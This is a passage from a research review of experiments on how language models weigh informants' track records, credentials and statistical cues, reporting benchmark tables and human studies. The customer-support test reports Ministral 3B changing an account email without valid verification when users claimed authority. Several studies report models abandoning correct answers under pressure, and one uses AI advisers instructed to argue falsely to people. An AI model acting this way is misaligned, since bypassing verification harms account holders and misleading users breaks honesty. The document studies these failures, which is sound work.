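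The studies also differ in whether the model could write anything before answering. Both switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning, but Guan let it think briefly in its reply, so it could write down who had the better record and then use that. Zhang and colleagues allowed only a one-letter reply. Writing first may well help, but it cannot be essential, because the rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points with the same one-letter replies.

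The rule's success suggests that the wording of the question matters too. The binder question is which answer the supplied evidence better supports, and a model might take "evidence" to mean the photographs and documents. Guan asks how likely the claim is to be true, and any information the model has about the forecaster is relevant to that.

The hosting may also differ. Guan ran Qwen through a single hosting company, after an earlier run that used several gave different results.

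The most likely explanation is that Qwen3.5-27B can use a track record, and does so when little else bears on the claim or when the prompt draws attention to the record. Otherwise, its answer tends to depend on other cues. To test this, an experimenter could rerun the binder cases and separately vary whether the model may write before answering, whether it gives a rating or a choice, and whether the 10:00 record is present. If removing the 10:00 record alone made the track record's effect large, competing evidence would be the main reason the effect was small in the original cases.

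Reasoning could also explain some of the difference between 0 and 100 points. Zhang and colleagues ran all the Qwen models without reasoning, but used the providers' own settings for commercial models such as GPT-6 Sol, which may have reasoned before replying.

### What a ready-made record leaves out

A written record in the prompt saves the model from having to keep its own, and it can also signal that the record is relevant. Guan's log takes up much of the prompt and has no other obvious purpose, so a model could infer that it should affect the answer. The same twenty outcomes scattered through a month of messages would not give that hint.

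When the model receives the whole record at once, the experimenter sees only its final judgment. A model that stopped trusting an informant after one mistake and later came to trust it again could give the same answer as one that adjusted its trust gradually. The record also does not depend on the model's choices. If a working agent had given up on a forecaster after two bad weeks, it might never have collected the other eighteen weeks of the record.

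## Experiments in which the record builds up round by round

In Chen's escape-room game, an agent isn't told when a teammate was wrong. It has to work this out from later events, remember it, and decide whether it still matters in the next game.

Each of the four agents knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which is its part of the password. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and each one's score is the number of coins it has left. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if no one volunteers in a round, a random agent dies.

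Three of the four agents run on the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script, so Chen controls when D is wrong. The agents carry a running summary from one game to the next, except in the memoryless baseline.

### When agents stop checking

The table shows how often each model checked its teammates and what share of those checks went to D. In the condition with one failure, D was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten.

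| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always right | Checks per game, D wrong once | Share of checks on D, no memory | Share of checks on D, D wrong once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
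| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

When D was always right, the first four models made 58% to 85% fewer checks than without memory. GPT-5.4-mini checked little to begin with and cut back less, and Chen is inconsistent about whether its drop could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash still checked almost six times a game even though D was always right.

After D failed in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as much as it did without memory, even though D was right in all ten games that followed. GPT-5.1 and Opus checked less than they did without memory, but more than they did when D never failed.

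The models also differed in whom they checked. After D failed once, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed far more of their checks at D, who holds the fourth puzzle, instead of starting with the first two as usual. Opus and Sonnet did not, and Chen describes both as re-checking the whole team. That fits Opus, but Sonnet made no more checks after one failure than after none. When D failed in both of the first two games, Opus and Sonnet also aimed more than half of their checks at D.

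The models could also lose trust they had already formed. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus made 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 2.9, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 when D was always right.

### Recovery and clustered failures

A teammate who failed early regained the models' trust more slowly than a faultless one earned it, as the Beta-Bernoulli formula recommends.

The timing of failures mattered more than this formula can explain. In the games where D was right, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D if D's failures came in games 1 and 2, but only 24% if they came in games 1 and 5. The figures for Opus were 53% and 37%. An agent that merely counted mistakes would be slightly more suspicious after two early failures, because it would have seen few right answers by then. Averaged over the same games, its estimate of D's error rate would be 42% for the adjacent failures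 and 39% for the separated ones.

Chen suggests that when the agents write their summaries, they treat two failures in a row as evidence of an unreliable teammate, but rarely see a pattern in two isolated failures. Alternatively, an isolated mistake may be harder to notice or to blame on D, since the game never announces mistakes. The summaries could help settle this by showing whether the agents recorded each failure.

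### Trust or thrift?

Chen argues that the models were not merely saving coins, but comparing runs with a faultless D to runs without memory does not establish this. Multiplying each model's checks by D's share suggests that 71% to 96% of the reduction in the four models' checks involved teammates other than D. Those teammates ran on the same model and solved easy arithmetic puzzles, so they may have earned trust too. But a model that had only learned that teams usually escape without much checking would behave the same way.

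The conditions in which D fails are better evidence. GPT-5.1, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked more after one failure than after none, although the prices were the same in both conditions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also changed their usual order to check D, which saving money would not explain. The evidence for Sonnet comes only from repeated failures.

These models therefore respond to a teammate's record, but the 58% to 85% reductions don't measure trust in D alone, because the agents may also have learned to save coins. An experimenter could test this by replacing D with a newcomer after ten faultless games and telling the agents about the change. If they started checking the fourth puzzle again, that would suggest they had trusted D in particular and had not only learned to save coins.

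The samples are small, with five runs per model for the faultless D and ten for each pattern of failures. The reductions in the four models are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, but the differences between models are much less certain.

### When caution kills

GPT-5.1 scored highest in every condition, from 3.8 coins per agent when D was always right to 2.6 when D failed in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest in every condition, between 0.7 and 1.2.

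Across the conditions with failures, agents running on GPT-5.1 survived 84% of the time and those running on Gemini 2.5 Flash 44%. The rule that eliminates someone when nobody volunteers caused 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths. GPT-5.1 agents were readier to volunteer, and about 5% of them died by volunteering a wrong password, compared with about 0.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their overall survival was still much higher because so few of them died when nobody volunteered.

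The ranking of the other models depended on how reliable D was. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was faultless, but its score fell from 3.8 to 1.9 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet's fell only from 3.1 to 2.7. These results depend on the game's rules, which make every round of delay dangerous. Where waiting does little harm and a wrong action is disastrous, constant checking could be the better policy.

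### Choosing the best response to a partner's record

Chu and Huang make mistakes much easier to notice. They tell the model in the prompt how likely each partner is to succeed, what each action costs and how the partner may change. The model sees the feedback from each of its three decisions. The benchmark's 324 scenarios range from resolving conflicting advice to delegating jobs, and the best action is known at every point.

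In one scenario, the agent has to get three jobs done: a small job of type X, a job of type Y, and a larger job of type X. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that never fails. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at X. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. The same odds apply separately to Y. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12, and the backup costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's skill at X, leaving it good or weak with equal probability.

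Before the agent has seen any work, the partner's chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 72%. Delegating the first job therefore has an expected loss of 4 × 0.28 = 1.12, which is less than the backup's price of 1.8. The result then determines what to do about the last job:

- If the partner succeeds, the probability that it is good at X rises to 0.63/0.72, or 87.5%. The possible reset lowers this to 72.5%, which gives a 73.5% chance of success on the last job. Delegating it has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, so the agent should delegate again.
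- If the partner fails, the probability that it is good at X falls to 25%, and the possible reset raises it to 35%. The chance of success is then 51%. Delegating has an expected loss of 5.88, so the agent should pay 3.5 for the backup.

The result of the Y job should not affect either choice, since skill at Y is independent of skill at X.

An agent that buys the backup for the first job learns nothing about the partner, and should then buy it for the last job too. Its total expected cost is 7.54, compared with 6.63 for an agent that delegates the first job. Delegating saves 0.68 on the first job, and the other 0.23 comes from having seen the partner work.

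Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories to test whether models change their action when the evidence calls for it and keep it otherwise. The table shows in how many pairs each model did this, and in how many both its actions were also the best available. The last two columns cover scenarios in which a test was not worth its price, and scenarios in which the agent should accept a higher immediate cost to learn about a partner.

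| Model | All three decisions best | Changed or kept its action correctly (of 36) | Both actions best (of 36) | Bought a needless test (of 32) | Paid to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 36 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 36 | 35 | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 36 | 34 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 33 | 29 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 36 | 31 | 29 | 1 |
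| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 35 | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 32 | 29 | 14 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions were almost perfect. The other models usually moved in the right direction but often chose too much protection. In one pair of histories, a contractor either passes or fails a quality check. After a pass, the best choice is to keep the default contract. After a failure, the best choice is a more expensive contract that rewards performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a pass and an even safer guaranteed contract after a failure. A test that checked only whether they responded to the evidence would have scored both models as correct.

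In 17 of the 32 scenarios, no test result could have reduced later costs, but Sonnet 5 bought a test in 15 of those 17. The models skipped worthwhile tests less often. Haiku 4.5 did so the most, in 8 of 42 scenarios.

Yet Sonnet 5 almost never accepted a higher immediate cost to learn about advisers through ordinary work. In a route-planning scenario, the agent can use one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both costs slightly less at first (1.84 against 1.86), but the agent then learns only whether at least one route worked. Using one route shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet 5 reserved both. In seven pairs of matched scenarios, it always chose to get the useful information when the prompt offered an audit, and never did when that required assigning work differently. It seems to take the value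 of information into account mainly when an action is labelled as a check.

These mistakes could come from misjudging the partner or from choosing badly given a correct judgment. To find out which, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states in 24 scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight and made five new ones. Qwen3.8 27B made all the best decisions in 20 scenarios, up from 12, but mostly because it gave fewer unreadable replies.

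The corrected errors suggest that poor estimates caused some of the mistakes, while the new errors show that a correct estimate does not guarantee a correct action. However, Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per condition. A model whose choice varies between runs would correct some errors and introduce others if simply asked again, so some of these changes may be noise.

### Negotiators who identify the saboteur

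In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, agents must judge a counterpart's intentions, not its accuracy. Five parties negotiate the terms of a project, such as a permit programme for delivery hubs. The terms cover five issues with four options each, and a deal needs four of the five votes. Every party has private scores for the options and a minimum total it should accept. One party is secretly a saboteur that wants the talks to fail. In every game, at least one deal would satisfy all four honest parties.

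The same parties play 20 games of up to 15 rounds. After each game, every agent reads the public transcript and gives each counterpart a trust score between 0 and 1. Only these scores carry over to the next game. The agents produce them using the beta reputation formula, a fixed rubric, or their own criteria.

An agent counts as detecting the saboteur if it trusts the saboteur less than every honest party, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. In games with two stubborn bargainers among the honest parties, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast passed this test in 82.5% to 100% of cases by the fifth game. Over all 20 games, Gemini did best with its own criteria (98%) and Grok with the rubric (95% to 97%). The beta formula was the most dependable method, at about 90% or more for both models.

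Even so, the scores barely improved the negotiations unless the prompt also explained how to use them in proposals and votes. The table shows how often the parties reached a deal in games with one stubborn bargainer.

| Trust scores given to the agents | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 36.5% |
| Beta formula, no instructions | 35.5% | 45.0% |
| Beta formula, with instructions | 68.5% | 46.0% |
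| Rubric, no instructions | 37.0% | 43.0% |
| Rubric, with instructions | 58.0% | 42.5% |
| Own criteria, no instructions | 45.0% | 48.5% |
| Own criteria, with instructions | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, with instructions | 49.0% | 31.0% |
| Random scores, with instructions | 55.5% | 33.5% |

The largest gain was 23 points, for Grok with instructions. Accurate scores may not explain all of it, because Grok's deal rate also rose by 10 points with random scores, though that rise could be chance. The 13-point difference between accurate and random scores is therefore a more cautious estimate of how much it helped to know who the saboteur was. Gemini gained at most 16 points, and no version clearly helped it in games with two stubborn bargainers.

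Better scores do not explain Grok's improvement. In a further test, Grok's agents received the instructions along with scores formed by other Grok agents that had not seen the instructions. With one stubborn bargainer, adding the instructions raised the share of deals by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points compared with giving agents the same kind of scores alone. As in Zhang and colleagues' binder experiment, the information was already in the prompt, but the agents had not used it. With two stubborn bargainers, the gain was only 3.5 to 8 percentage points and could be due to chance.

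A deal passes with one rejection but fails with two. The saboteur usually casts one, so an honest agent that has identified the saboteur should conclude that its own vote is probably decisive. In games with two stubborn bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations included a proposal that every honest party could have accepted, but that one stubborn bargainer rejected along with the saboteur. This bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases noted that its own vote was decisive. When given instructions, Grok's agents argued more often that the saboteur would keep blocking, and settled with the parties they trusted.

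Trust scores also depended on what an agent took trustworthiness to mean. When Grok agents used their own criteria with instructions, the stubborn bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, and the more flexible ones gave it 0.31. Stubborn agents often read constant rejection as consistency and reliability, while flexible ones read it as unwillingness to cooperate. The beta formula and the rubric, which define good and bad conduct in advance, largely removed this difference.

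With reasoning switched on, two other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, already reached deals about 95% of the time without trust scores, so the scores could not help them much in this game. A stronger negotiator may need the information less.

### Earlier tests with groups of peers

Two benchmarks from 2025 had already varied the history between a model and its peers, mainly to study conformity. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, in which six peers answer a reasoning question before the model does. In the trust condition, the peers are right in the earlier rounds and then all give the same wrong answer. In the doubt condition, they are wrong in the earlier rounds and then all give the right answer. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct.

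Weng and colleagues measured how often models got questions wrong after seeing peers' answers, using only questions that each model had answered correctly alone. The average for five large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B, was 23.5% when peers with no history gave a wrong answer and 31.3% when peers with a good history did. It was 47.2% in the doubt condition, where the peers now agreed with the model's original answer.

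It can be reasonable for a model to be misled by peers who have always been right, but abandoning a right answer because bad peers endorse it is harder to defend. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a question with four options, and peers who were wrong five times out of five then endorse that answer. If the model treats the peers as one informant whose mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, its confidence should drop only to 67%, so it should keep its answer. The models may have overreacted to the peers' record. But five rounds of wrong answers in the prompt could also make a model less accurate in general, and BenchForm has no condition with an equally long, irrelevant history to rule this out.

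Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a quiz called KAIROS that gives each peer a "trust level" from 0% to 100%. The level is the share of earlier rounds in which the peer agreed with the model's own answer, right or wrong, so KAIROS tests the effect of past agreement rather than past accuracy. Models usually lost more right answers than they gained after seeing their peers' answers. Training that rewarded correct answers in these group settings produced the best overall performance, but also made the models' accuracy more sensitive to what their peers said.

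The models in BenchForm date from 2024 or earlier, and several newer ones are better at telling reliable informants from unreliable ones. After one failure, GPT-5.1 focused on the teammate who had failed, and in Zhou and colleagues' test, a historically reliable peer rarely misled GPT-5-mini. Neither model was tested on BenchForm, so these results come from different tasks and don't measure improvement directly.

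Seeing a longer history can also make agents less cooperative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven models play four games of cooperation for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see. Showing more rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In a trust game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 9.5% of the time when it could see 80. Much of the cooperation returned when they replaced the visible history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone cooperated, so the record of past uncooperative moves did more to reduce cooperation than the length of the text did. These games test willingness to cooperate, not accuracy, but they suggest that an agent with a complete record may find it hard to trust an informant again after past errors.

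### People advised by an unreliable assistant

Human adults do not always learn from an adviser's record either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. During the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. It agreed with each participant twice and disagreed twice, so agreement did not indicate how accurate it was.

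In the third of four experiments, the last conversation was about the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had learned the correct answer after every earlier conversation, 67% of those whose adviser had always been right gave in, compared with 21% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. Among participants who had received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

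The 67% who followed the good adviser may have been reasonable to do so, because they had learned from feedback that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, while the adviser had been right all four times. The participants without feedback had no comparable information, so they failed to prefer the better adviser mostly because they did not detect mistakes. The negotiating agents, by contrast, knew who the saboteur was but did not act on that knowledge.

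People seemed to trust advisers a lot at first and less as they saw mistakes. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, advisers persuaded 88% to 90% of participants in the last conversation, whatever their record. In the first experiment, where everyone received feedback, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the participants it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. By contrast, Chen's models mostly checked a great deal at first and less as the teammate proved reliable. However, an agent in the escape room could pay to find out whether a teammate was right, and the participants could not.

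A good record helped language model advisers more than human ones. In the fourth experiment, where all participants received feedback and some advisers were other people, a language model with a perfect record persuaded 90% of participants in the last conversation, while one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Participants usually recognised the language model as an AI, but its messages were also much longer, so the experiment cannot show whether participants gave more weight to an AI's record or responded to better arguments.

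Without feedback in the second experiment, participants correctly rated the always-right adviser as making fewer mistakes than the others, but were no more likely to follow its advice. With feedback in the first experiment, they recognised that the always-wrong adviser was unreliable, but could not tell why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, although the adviser had instructions to argue for the wrong answers.

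## Experiments on signs of competence other than a record

An agent that meets an informant for the first time has no track record to consult, so it can judge competence only from other cues, such as a job title, a well-known name or an account of how the informant reached an answer. In experiments from 2026, these cues often changed models' answers, sometimes even when the model could have discovered that the cue was worthless.

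### A sound method with impossible numbers

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) placed an AI assistant in a workplace chat where four sources disagree about a number. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know a software company's customer retention rate. A senior partner, a bank and one of the company's customers put the figure at 80% to 85%, while the firm's analyst puts it at 49%. The assistant must give a single estimate. The other two scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

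Some versions of the analyst's message give only the figure. Others add a suitable method, such as a model built on 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts. Some of these also report statistics, which are either valid (a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52%) or impossible (48.97% to 49.03%). With 2,400 accounts, the uncertainty is about 2 percentage points either way, and the impossible interval would require more than ten million accounts.

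When the analyst was the only dissenter, the analyst's figure alone had little influence on the six models' estimates. Describing a suitable method moved the estimates much closer to the analyst's. Valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that extra effect. An unsuitable method described in similar jargon had almost no effect, so technical language alone was not enough to move the estimates.

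Yet all six models identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of reviews when they saw only the analyst's claim and had to review its statistics. The table compares the three scenarios. Influence is the analyst's share of the four sources' total effect on the estimate, averaged over the six models, so 25% would mean equal weight.

| Scenario | Reviews that identified the flaw, by model | Influence of a bare figure | With a method | With a method and valid statistics | With a method and impossible statistics |
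|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 23% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising returns | 0–23% | 39% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease prevalence | 20–97% | 37% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

The figure was 74% overall but differed greatly between scenarios. In the retention scenario, impossible statistics added only about 30% as much influence as valid ones. In the advertising scenario, the models rarely found the flaw even when asked to look for it, so they probably also missed it when not asked.

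The disease scenario shows most clearly that models can have an ability and not use it. The analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between two measures that are too noisy to correlate above about 0.75. Five of the six models noticed this flaw in at least 75% of reviews, but in the chat the impossible correlation had more influence than a valid one of 0.71.

In the retention scenario, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the impossible interval 12% to 29% of the time, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three quarters of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but then settled on an estimate of 52% to 55%, more than 80% of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's figure.

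### Asking the models to check

The review task has a different number of sources from the chat, and it also tells the model to look for errors. Pradhan and Goley therefore added instructions to the chat. A general instruction to evaluate all sources critically made almost no difference. The table shows the effects of telling the models to check that each source's statistics are consistent, and of giving them a checklist that names the exact flaws. The score is a version of the weight of advice, where 0 means that the estimate matches the other sources' average and 1 means that it matches the analyst's figure.

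| Model | No instruction: valid / impossible | Told to verify: valid / impossible | Checklist: valid / impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.46 | 0.81 / 0.70 |
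| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 / 0.48 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.26 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions produced general scepticism, because models that lost trust in impossible statistics also lost trust in valid ones. This is a little harsh, because the checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, and GPT-5.4 kept most of its trust in the valid ones. But the checklist is not a practical remedy, since whoever writes it must already know which flaws to expect. It also made Qwen and OLMo trust the impossible statistics more. A developer could use the instruction to verify, but it clearly improved discrimination only in Opus.

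Pradhan and Goley then examined Qwen and OLMo with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries a particular piece of information. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so it could not succeed by learning one scenario's vocabulary. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

During the chat, a probe for telling suitable methods from unsuitable ones scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, while a probe for telling valid statistics from impossible ones scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models saw the claim alone, the statistics probe scored 0.87 and 0.88. This suggests that the models represent whether the statistics make sense when they review a single claim, but not when they weigh several sources.

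The probe results are less conclusive than the behavioural results. The scores for statistics count a probe that is consistently wrong as a success, because the signal pointed in opposite directions in different scenarios. The comparison between the two kinds of probe is also uneven, since the descriptions of the two methods differ by whole sentences and the statistics differ by only a few characters. A probe that finds nothing may also have missed information stored in a more complicated form.

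### Names and institutions

An informant's name or type can suggest competence even without a description of its method. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured sources with more readers or followers, but an academic title had only a slight effect.

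Repetition could reverse these preferences. When the prompt contained a social media user's table twice, the models favored it over a government agency's table, and their answer probabilities shifted by an average of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when two different users each had a table, but only 6 when both users were named above a single table. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

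Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they further trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7, even for types of source absent from the training data.

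A real news outlet's name can influence a model more than the content of its report. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had 12 models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news reports on 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names while leaving the reports unchanged noticeably altered which reports the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. The models also used credentials inconsistently, and could judge an outlet differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age or its founding year, which is the same information.

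Some of these preferences are sensible, though. When Khan and colleagues attached journal names to research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% for computer vision papers. A reader who knew nothing else about the papers might also favor the journal more for medicine than for computer vision.

Models seem to respond slightly more to a news site's popularity than to its reliability, though neither matters much. In their Learn2Discern benchmark, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the size of models' revisions had a correlation of 0.07 with a site's popularity and 0.03 with its published reliability score. Making the models rate a site before they revised their answer raised the correlation with reliability only to 0.09. The study distinguished misjudging a site's reliability from failing to act on a correct judgment, and found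 that models did both. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

### A physicist and a spiritual leader

Guan tested whether the value of a source's label depends on the topic, using obscure New-Age statements from an earlier study of people in 24 countries. One of them is about "exploring the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". The prompt attributes each statement to a particle physicist or a spiritual leader, and the model rates its credibility from 1 to 7.

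A sample of 301 participants from the earlier study gave the physicist 0.64 points more than the spiritual leader. When the six models answered as themselves, they all gave the spiritual leader more, by between 0.5 and 4.6 points. When they imitated the human participants, four still favoured the spiritual leader and two showed no preference.

Guan then replaced the New-Age vocabulary in the statements with physics terms, such as "entropy" and "decoherence", keeping them just as meaningless. The physicist now got the higher rating in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and format. The models seem to favor whoever fits the subject, whereas people seem to give scientists credit even outside science.

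Neither pattern is clearly correct, because the statements don't mean anything that could be true or false. The models may have been rating how natural each statement sounded coming from that speaker. The experiment also used only two statements of each kind, and the largest differences arose because Qwen and Llama always gave the physicist the lowest rating on the New-Age statements.

### Experts who give the wrong answer

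On ordinary questions, labeling a source as an expert can make a model give up a correct answer. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions without help, then asked each question again with a sentence saying that some source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often the models switched to that option after answering correctly at first.

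| Model | A subject expert | Most people | Another AI assistant | A source that is right 90% of the time | A source that is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66% | 9% | 11% | 59% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 13% | 1% | 20% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 20% | 18% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 9% | 7% | 10% | 7% |

The expert label had the largest effect on every model, larger even than a stated accuracy of 90%. Gemma and Claude responded strongly to the stated accuracy, while Qwen and GPT-5.4 hardly distinguished between 90% and 20%. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) similarly reports that influence rises with the endorser's stated expertise, and that models become more confident in the errors that highly qualified endorsers lead them into.

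Guo and colleagues told three small models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. All three sources made that answer more likely, and the professor had only slightly more influence than the friend or the dog. Part of the effect on these models therefore seems to come from mentioning an answer, whatever the source's expertise, so an experiment on labels needs a source that nobody should believe as a comparison.

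### When a label is good evidence

A model that follows an expert may be acting reasonably. Ravikiran and Vohra themselves selected the wrong options, and the models had no way of knowing this. Without help, the models were right only about half the time, so a real expert would usually have known better than they did.

These results give a rough estimate of how often experts must be right for the label to improve accuracy. The models' accuracy was 50% with an irrelevant sentence, 85% when the expert endorsed the right answer and 30% when the expert endorsed a wrong one. If experts are right with probability q, the models' accuracy with the label is 30% + 55% × q. This exceeds 50% when q is above about 36%, which any genuine expert should manage. The danger is that anyone can write "a subject expert chose this" in a prompt, even when it is false.

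A model should give less weight to an informant's stated expertise when it can examine the evidence itself. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave five models questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt that was meant to settle the answer. Another assistant then disagreed without giving a reason. GPT-4o-mini gave up 10.0% of its correct answers when the assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when the assistant was labelled a specialist in the field.

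Changing an answer can also correct a mistake, but a model that is usually right has few mistakes to correct. If a model gets 90 answers out of 100 right and then abandons one right answer in ten, it loses nine and has to correct nine of its ten mistakes to make up for them. Disagreement from a specialist made all five models lose more right answers than they gained, lowering their accuracy by 1.9 to 16.1 points.

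The specialist label did not always cause the errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the disagreeing assistant was a specialist than when it was anonymous. When Tang and Lin gave both kinds of assistant the same argument, the label made three commercial models change their answers 4 to 6 points more often, but four newer models only about 2 points more often.

### Users who insist

A user's claim to be an expert is even weaker evidence, because anyone can make it. Basta and colleagues tested seven models with simulated users who challenged them, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, by claiming expertise, citing a textbook, repeating themselves or simply disagreeing.

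They measured how well each model distinguished the two cases with a quantity called sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(share of concessions when the user is right) − z(share of concessions when the user is wrong)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that concedes to 80% of correct users and 20% of wrong ones has a sensitivity of 1.68. A model that concedes to 99% of correct users and 74% of wrong ones has the same sensitivity, although it concedes far more often. Sensitivity therefore measures how well a model distinguishes correct users from wrong ones, separately from its general willingness to concede.

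Two versions of GPT-6 Luna scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and conceded to wrong users at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B conceded to wrong users at least 96% of the time, and to correct users about as often.

Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling whether the user was right. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real titles could have used the citation to judge better. More forceful wording had little further effect, and models were most likely to concede at the first challenge.

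Models that gave in on answers did not necessarily give in on actions. In a second experiment, the models worked in customer support and could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five models, including Llama, never made the change without valid verification. Ministral 3B made it without valid verification in 36% of the conversations where the user claimed authority, but in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure, including claims that other people agreed with the user. The other models probably resisted because they had a clear rule and a reliable message about whether it applied. They had neither when defending an answer.

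Basta and colleagues also told three models to change an answer only for a reason that survived re-examination. When users claimed authority, this instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but also how often it gave in to correct users from 99% to 38%. Only Llama became clearly better at distinguishing wrong users from correct ones under any kind of pressure.

### A title against a record

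*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing professional status against a contrary track record. The study varied how the prompt described another agent, including its professional status and its track record. The stated record affected the answers of all three small models more than the professional status did.

This is compatible with the larger effect of the expert label in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment. The label and the 90% accuracy appeared in separate prompts there, and a model may treat a subject expert as right more than 90% of the time. If a prompt gave both a title and a poor record, the model would not have to infer the expert's accuracy from the title.

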